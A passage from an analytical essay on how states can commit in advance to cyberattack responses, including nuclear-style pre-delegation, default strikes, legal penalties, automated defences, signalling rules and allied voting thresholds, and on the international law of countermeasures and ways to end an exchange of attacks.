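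## What can a state commit to in advance while a human still decides?

Responding to a cyberattack requires deciding whether the event was an attack, who was behind it, whether to punish them, how severely, and when to stop. A government can bind itself on some of these decisions in advance and leave the rest to people at the time.

### Orders given in advance

Under pre-delegation, a state decides in advance who may act, and a commander judges whether the circumstances call for it. Feaver and Geers, in *When the Urgency of Time and Circumstances Clearly Does Not Permit*, describe the American nuclear version. In 1957 President Eisenhower authorised the armed forces to use nuclear weapons in certain circumstances if there was no time for the president to decide. Up to seven senior commanders held such authority at some point between his presidency and Gerald Ford's in the 1970s.

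These orders were a simple precaution against an attack that killed the president or cut him off. But a commander who can act alone must hold everything needed to give a valid launch order, so his crews can't tell an unauthorised order from a genuine one. Officers may also read their authority broadly. In 1957 General Curtis LeMay told a presidential commission that if he saw Soviet aircraft massing for an attack, he would destroy them before they took off.

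Some of the instructions were crude. One plan called, under certain circumstances, for a full nuclear response against both the Soviet Union and China if the president was dead or missing. In effect, the plan attributed the attack to both countries in advance. In October 1968 President Johnson's advisers recommended changing it to allow a response against only one of the two countries and to rule out a nuclear response to a conventional attack.

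Feaver and Geers find the case for cyber pre-delegation weaker, because attribution is harder and a cyberattack is less likely to be catastrophic. They expect commanders to receive authority mainly for defence. Under their proposal, a commander could block an attack without knowing who was behind it, but would need positive attribution for significant retaliation. If blocking failed, the commander could stop only the hostile program on the attacking computer. The next step would be to shut down the whole computer, and the commander could physically attack it only in extreme cases.

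Standing orders may make punishment more likely, since a commander who ignores them has to explain why. Suppose ministers would punish an identified attacker 30 per cent of the time and a commander with standing orders would do so 60 per cent of the time. Deterrence in the two-step game needs a 40 per cent chance of punishment, so the standing orders would deter an attacker who was sure to be identified. But if investigators identify the attacker in only six cases out of ten, the chance of punishment under standing orders falls to 36 per cent, which is too low.

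Attackers have to know that the orders exist, but Feaver and Geers note that revealing too much shows an enemy how to defeat the system. Britain handles this on its nuclear submarines with a handwritten letter from the prime minister, locked in a safe on board. The letter's existence is public knowledge, but normally the commander never reads it and it is destroyed at the end of the tour.

### A strike that goes ahead unless someone cancels it

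Ministers who have to approve a strike can quietly let the matter drop. If the strike will go ahead by default, whoever cancels it has to answer for that afterwards. Reluctant ministers may therefore let through a strike they would never have ordered.

Letting a strike go ahead unless ministers cancel it makes the threat more credible, but it also lets more mistakes through. In an invented example, a machine prepares a strike on the right state after 80 per cent of real attacks and gives ministers two weeks to consider it. If each strike needs their approval and they approve three in ten, the attacker faces a 24 per cent chance of punishment. If strikes go ahead by default and they cancel four in ten, the chance is 48 per cent, which is enough to deter the attacker. But the machine also prepares some strikes against innocent states. Ministers might approve only 5 per cent of those under the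 first rule, but fail to cancel 30 per cent under the second. The chance of punishment would then double, while wrongful strikes would rise sixfold.

The countdown helps only if better evidence arrives before it ends. In Solar Sunrise, a ten-minute countdown would have ended long before investigators found the teenagers. If an attack cuts ministers off from the machine, the strike goes ahead without their judgment, much as Perimeter passed launch authority to its crew when contact with the leaders was lost. A designer worried about errors could make a lost connection stop the countdown, but an attacker who knew this would try to cut the connection.

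### Penalties fixed by law

A legislature can set the penalty in advance and let people decide who was responsible for an attack. For instance, a law might require the government to freeze a foreign state's assets within thirty days after an independent panel finds that state responsible for a cyberattack on a hospital. The panel would not have to weigh the diplomatic consequences of its finding, and ministers would have no say over the penalty.

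Anyone can read such a law, and the penalty doesn't depend on a secret flaw in the target's software. If the panel was wrong, the government can return the assets. But ministers who are reluctant to start a quarrel can still withhold intelligence from the panel, and if the law lets them waive the penalty, the attacker can press them to do so.

A legal rule can also require restraint. The National Interest's *The Case for a Cyber Deterrence Plan that Works* suggests using policy declarations, treaties and standing military orders to bind a government to the policy that Baliga and colleagues favour, including restraint when attribution is unclear.

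Leventopoulos, Pipyros and Gritzalis (2024) work out a more detailed scheme in *Retaliating against cyber-attacks*, without endorsing it. They took the idea from NATO's procedures for hijacked aircraft, drawn up after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Officials grade an attack from I to V for severity and rate its attribution as low, medium or high, where high means investigators can name the culprit within 48 hours. They then look up the response in a grid, and a human authority makes the final decision. Only the gravest attacks with high attribution lead to physical force, which the head of state or defence minister must approve.

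The grid is weakest in how it handles uncertainty. It recommends a cyber response to any attack of level III or above, even when attribution is low, which can mean that the evidence points to two different culprits. A "cyber response" in the scheme can be defensive, but the instructions for that phase refer to launching cyberattacks. An official following the grid could therefore have to order an attack without knowing who was responsible.

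### Automatic defence and limited automatic responses

A government can also automate its defences and leave decisions about punishment to people. Feaver and Geers argue that defenders can stop most cyberattacks by purely defensive means. This reduces how believable a threat of punishment has to be, though it doesn't make the threat itself more believable. If automatic blocking cuts the attacker's gain in the two-step game from 4 to 1, a punishment chance of just over 10 per cent is enough to deter the attacker. Even a hesitant cabinet might be that likely to retaliate.

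The defender could go further and let a machine do limited, temporary harm. It might lock the ministry responsible for an attack out of its email for as long as the attack lasts, up to three days. If the machine locked out the wrong ministry, people there would get their email back.

Such a response works best against a long attack. Suppose the attacker gains 4 for each hour of a blackout and loses 5 for each hour of the lockout. Once the lockout starts, each further hour of the blackout leaves the attacker 1 worse off. But if the machine takes an hour to identify the attacker, the attacker can stop after that hour and keep its 4. To deter short attacks, the machine would have to continue the lockout until the attacker paid compensation. Somebody would then have to judge how much was due, and a three-day limit might let the attacker wait out the lockout instead of paying.

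### A rule for signals instead of a rule for striking

The designs so far all bind a government to some kind of response. In *Designing Signals for Deterrence*, Sawada, Boleslavsky and colleagues (2026) instead propose binding it to a rule for the signals it sends before anyone attacks, while leaving it free to fight or back down.

In the model, a challenger wants something that a defender holds, such as a piece of territory. The defender is either resolute, and will fight for it, or irresolute, and will give it up. Only the defender knows which. It could show its resolve by paying for a military exercise, but an irresolute defender would pay for one too if that kept the challenger away. A resolute defender therefore has to spend so much that an irresolute one would not find it worth the money to bluff, an approach known as sinking costs.

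The proposal is to fix the rule before the defender knows how resolute it will be. A parliament might decide in a quiet year that the government must hold a small exercise if it later finds the territory worth fighting for, and must hold none otherwise. If the rule binds, an irresolute government can't bluff by holding an exercise, so even the cheapest visible one is now enough to show resolve.

When the defender is more likely than not to be resolute, the best rule reverses, so that an irresolute government holds the exercise and a resolute one shows its resolve by doing nothing. If an exercise costs 0.1 and the defender has an 80 per cent chance of being resolute, reversing the rule cuts the average cost from 0.08 to 0.02.

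The rival approach is for the government to tie its hands with a promise it would suffer for breaking. A version of the paper's numerical example shows when each approach does better. The territory is worth 3 to a resolute defender and 0.8 to an irresolute one. The defender would win a war 60 per cent of the time, but fighting reduces its payoff by 1.5. War is therefore worth 0.3 to the resolute defender (0.6 × 3 − 1.5) and −1.02 to the irresolute one. The challenger's value for the territory is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1.5, and war reduces its payoff by 0.4. A third of challengers would attack even if they knew that the defender would fight. The table assumes a 30 per cent chance that the defender is resolute.

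| Approach | Defender's average payoff | Chance of war |
|---|---|---|
| Costly signals, chosen at the time | 0.47 | 10% |
| Costly signals, fixed by a rule | 0.60 | 10% |
| A promise that costs at most 0.6 to break | 0.44 | 17% |
| A promise that can cost 1.1 to break | 0.77 | 33% |

A penalty of 0.6 is too small to stop an irresolute government from bluffing. Challengers know this, so they test promises more often, and sometimes find that the government meant it. A penalty of 1.1 is large enough that even an irresolute government would rather fight than break its word. That deters two-thirds of challengers, which gives the defender its highest payoff, but it leads to war with the remaining third.

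Sawada and colleagues prove under fairly general conditions that the signalling rule beats the promise whenever the penalty is too small either to prevent bluffing or to force the government to fight. When the penalty is large enough to do either, the promise gives the defender a higher payoff. War is always at least as likely under the promise as under the rule. They also cite research suggesting that governments seldom face penalties that large.

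They suggest that a law or an algorithm could carry out the rule. The American system of military alert levels, known as DEFCON, is a partial precedent because it links each threat level to planned actions that are costly and visible. On one day of the Cuban missile crisis, Defence Secretary Robert McNamara advised against lowering the alert because the Soviets would notice at once, even though keeping bombers ready was using up large quantities of spare parts.

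Cyber forces are poorly suited to this kind of signal because, as Axelrod points out, most of them can reach full readiness without visible mobilisation. A state would have to use something more public, such as calling up reservists or disconnecting its ministries from the internet for a day. Enforcing the rule is harder. An irresolute cabinet could claim to be resolute and hold the exercise anyway, and a court or an algorithm would struggle to prove otherwise. Sawada and colleagues leave the case of a government that can alter its plan to later research. A government that obeyed the rule would also have to admit when it was weak, and in the model every challenger then attacks it.

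### Allies who vote

An alliance can fix a voting rule in advance and let each member decide how to vote. *Collective deterrence as a classification problem* (Aambø, 2026) models a coalition that jointly owns its means of retaliation. The paper is mainly about nuclear weapons, but the arithmetic doesn't depend on the type of weapon.

Each member votes for retaliation with probability p if the suspect really attacked, and with probability q if it didn't. An innocent suspect may come under suspicion because of an accident or because somebody else attacked. If n members vote independently and the coalition retaliates when at least t of them say yes, the chance that it answers a real attack is

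R = the sum, for k from t to n, of C(n, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k members out of n. Replacing p with q gives the chance of retaliating against an innocent suspect. In one of Aambø's cases there are four members, p is 0.85 and q is 0.05.

| Votes needed | Answers a real attack | Strikes an innocent suspect |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 4 | 99.9% | 18.5% |
| 2 of 4 | 98.8% | 1.4% |
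| 3 of 4 | 89.0% | 0.05% |
| 4 of 4 | 52.2% | about 1 in 160,000 |

A state deciding alone would answer 85 per cent of real attacks and strike an innocent suspect 5 per cent of the time. Requiring two or three votes does better on both counts. Aambø recommends the rule with the largest gap between the two columns, which here is two of four. (The paper calls this the majority rule, although by its own definition a majority of four is three.)

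That measure gives a missed attack and a wrongful strike equal weight, which is hard to justify for retaliation. A 40 per cent chance of punishment is enough to deter the attacker in the two-step game, so requiring a unanimous vote would deter it with almost no risk to the innocent. If the attacker lost only 5 from punishment instead of 10, deterrence would require a chance above 80 per cent, and three votes would be the safest rule that achieved it. An alliance should therefore decide how much credibility it needs before it chooses a voting threshold.

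The calculation depends heavily on the votes being independent, which Aambø concedes is highly unlikely because allies share intelligence and talk to each other. If all four rely on the same report, they will all be right or wrong together, so every voting rule gives the same 85 and 5 per cent. A good false flag might fool them all. Allies could preserve some independence if each reached its finding before seeing the others'. This takes time, but punishment usually isn't urgent.

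### What the law asks of a countermeasure

In international law, a countermeasure is an otherwise unlawful act that a state takes in response to another state's unlawful act. The rules on countermeasures apply to responses short of force. An armed attack gives the victim a separate right of self-defence. A state may also respond with retorsion, an unfriendly but lawful act, such as suspending diplomatic relations, that needs no earlier wrong to justify it. Some penalties fixed by law would count as retorsion.

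CCDCOE's *Countermeasures*, a guide from a cyber defence research centre linked to NATO, collects the conditions for countermeasures and many governments' views of them. A countermeasure must target a state that has already broken an international obligation owed to the victim, and its purpose must be to make that state stop or repair the damage. It must be proportionate to the injury, must not involve force, and must end once the responsible state has met its obligations. GCSP's *Countermeasures in Cyberspace* (2024), a study from a security policy centre in Geneva, also lists reversibility as a condition. Before acting, the victim should normally call on the other state to comply, give notice of the countermeasure and offer to negotiate, but many governments allow an exception in urgent cases.

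A countermeasure meant only to punish fails the test of purpose. Canada, Costa Rica, the Czech Republic and Finland say in the guide that a countermeasure may not be retaliation or punishment. In the earlier example, a state wipes a foreign customs service's computers a week after an attack ended, when there is no attack left to stop, and the wiping can't be undone. If the victim wanted compensation, it could take a measure that it would lift on payment. Deterrence can't be the legal purpose of a countermeasure, though the threat of a lawful one may still deter attackers.

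A machine could satisfy some of the conditions quite well by keeping its response below a fixed limit, ending it when the attack stopped, and sending the demand and the notice within a second. It would have much more trouble establishing that a state was responsible and that the act broke an international obligation. According to the guide, courts tend to ask for "clear and convincing evidence", and a state that acts on an unfounded assessment may itself be responsible for a wrongful act. A defender that strikes when it is barely 60 per cent sure, as in the attribution model, might well not meet that standard.

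The legal conditions therefore best fit a capped, reversible response made after people have established who is responsible. They rule out the immediate version of the email lockout, at least where the machine has to identify the state by itself. Disabling a hijacked server in a third country is also legally awkward, because a countermeasure may be directed only at the responsible state. That action would need another legal ground, such as necessity or the third country's consent. Leventopoulos and colleagues' grid has the same problem whenever it recommends an attack despite weak attribution.

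Automatic retaliation also depends on access prepared in advance, and preparing it may be unlawful. Austria holds that the law of state responsibility can't justify entering another state's networks and planting "logic bombs" (hidden destructive code) before that state has done anything wrong. On this view, if planting them breaks international law, the preparations are unlawful even if the strike would have been allowed.

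### Where governments disagree

Much of this law is unsettled. *Countermeasures in international law and their role in cyberspace* (2024), a study from the British policy institute Chatham House, observes that neither state practice nor court decisions have worked out the conditions in enough detail, and it urges governments to publish clear positions.

Governments disagree about when a state must give notice before taking a countermeasure, which matters a great deal for an automatic system. Austria and the Czech Republic accept an exception for urgent cases. Costa Rica goes further and would drop the procedural steps whenever they would defeat the measure's purpose. Britain, in its statement in the CCDCOE collection, says notice is not required in all circumstances. Another government, in a statement in the Cyber Policy Portal, denies any absolute duty and suggests that notice is more practical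 in trade disputes, where a warning doesn't spoil the countermeasure. A cyber target that has been warned can close the route into its network.

They also disagree about timing. Denmark would limit countermeasures to the period in which the other state continues to break the law, though it doesn't think a victim has to suffer harm first. Britain argues that a wider pattern of cyber operations could justify a response, because a single operation may be over almost instantly. Britain's view would suit a state facing a campaign of short attacks. It would also make a machine's task harder, since the machine would have to detect the campaign as well as the latest attack.

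Brazil, the most doubtful state, questions whether all states accept the rules on countermeasures as binding law, and warns that the speed of cyber operations creates a high risk of escalation. Automating a state's response would add to that speed.

Allies who want to vote on retaliation also face a legal dispute over whether uninjured states may take countermeasures. Estonia argues that they may do so to support an injured state, and Costa Rica agrees if the injured state asks. France rejects this, and Canada sees too little evidence that the law allows it. Austria would permit it for breaches of obligations owed to the whole international community, but thinks a cyber operation would rarely breach them. Chatham House concludes that uninjured states may not take their own countermeasures but may help the injured state with its countermeasures. An alliance that accepted this view could vote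 on what help to give and leave the final decision on retaliation to the injured member.

### Ending an exchange

Any of these designs could still start an exchange of attacks, so a government needs a way to end one. In 2013 the United States and Russia set up a direct line for cyber crises between the White House and the Kremlin, connecting the American cybersecurity coordinator with a deputy secretary of Russia's Security Council. Such a line works only if both sides keep it open, and Axelrod reports that China apparently cut off its military hotline with the United States twice, for long periods, to protest American actions.

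A timed pause could slow an exchange enough for a telephone call to be useful. In the earlier model, where two machines each hit back 1.2 times as hard, total damage after sixty replies was about 338,000 times that of the first blow. If one state's machine instead replies once and then locks until a person restarts it, and the other machine only responds to attacks, the exchange ends after the other side's next reply. Total damage is then 3.64 times that of the first blow (1 + 1.2 + 1.44), so one state can stop the exchange alone. But if the other machine is designed to keep attacking until someone gives in, the pause offers no protection.

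An attacker could also exploit the lock by setting off the machine with a small attack, then launching a large one while the machine was locked. People would have to be able to order further retaliation during the pause, and the attacker would again have to guess what they would do.

Axelrod recommends building cyber weapons that their owner can turn off, and centralizing control so that nobody can prevent the national leadership from stopping an operation. He also recommends that states publicly declare that they design their weapons this way. States must also be able to restrain allies, proxies and patriotic hackers, because turning off a weapon doesn't end an attack if volunteers continue it.

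A state can make damage reversible by encrypting the target's files instead of deleting them, and handing over the key afterwards. But the target may by then have wiped its machines and started again, and the key can't restore appointments that patients missed. An adversary might also find the signal that turns the weapon off. A weapon that stops unless somebody renews the order every day would be safer, because a broken connection would then end the attack instead of prolonging it.

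A threat of automatic retaliation is more credible if ministers can stop the strike only after it has begun than if they can cancel it beforehand. An attacker may hope to escape punishment altogether if the strike can be cancelled. When ministers can only cut it short, the attacker knows that it will suffer at least some harm, and has a reason to negotiate. However, nobody can then prevent the first blow from landing on the wrong party.

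A public commitment also makes it harder to settle matters quietly. Axelrod cites a suggestion by the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, that a cyberattack could inflict a punishment that only the adversary's leaders would know about. Those leaders would then be under less pressure to hit back.

The ratings in this table are rough, and they assume that each system works as its designers intended.

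| Design | Credibility gained | Exposure to error | Ease of stopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-delegation to commanders | Some, if attackers know of the orders | Moderate, since a commander can doubt the evidence | Fairly easy while leaders can reach the commander |
| Strike unless someone cancels | Considerable | High with a short countdown, lower with a long one | Easy before the strike, hard afterwards |
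| Penalty fixed by law | Considerable, if ministers can't waive it | Low if the panel is careful | Slow, but the state can return frozen assets |
| Automatic defence, punishment by human order | None, but deterrence needs less | Low | Easy |
| Capped, reversible automatic response | High, but only for limited harm | High, though each mistake does less damage | Fairly easy if the response expires by itself |
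| Rule for costly signals | Depends on whether the rule really binds | Low, since a signal harms nobody abroad | Easy, because the state can still back down |
| Allied vote under a fixed rule | Falls as the number of votes needed rises | Very low if allies judge independently | Depends on whether stopping needs another vote |
| Fully automatic punishment | Highest | Highest | Hardest |

A state could combine several of these commitments, but they can interfere with each other. If a machine locks the email of another state's ministry within minutes and a panel clears that state a month later, the retaliating government has already harmed an innocent party. If the panel finds the state guilty, that state may argue that it has already been punished and treat the legal penalty as a new attack.
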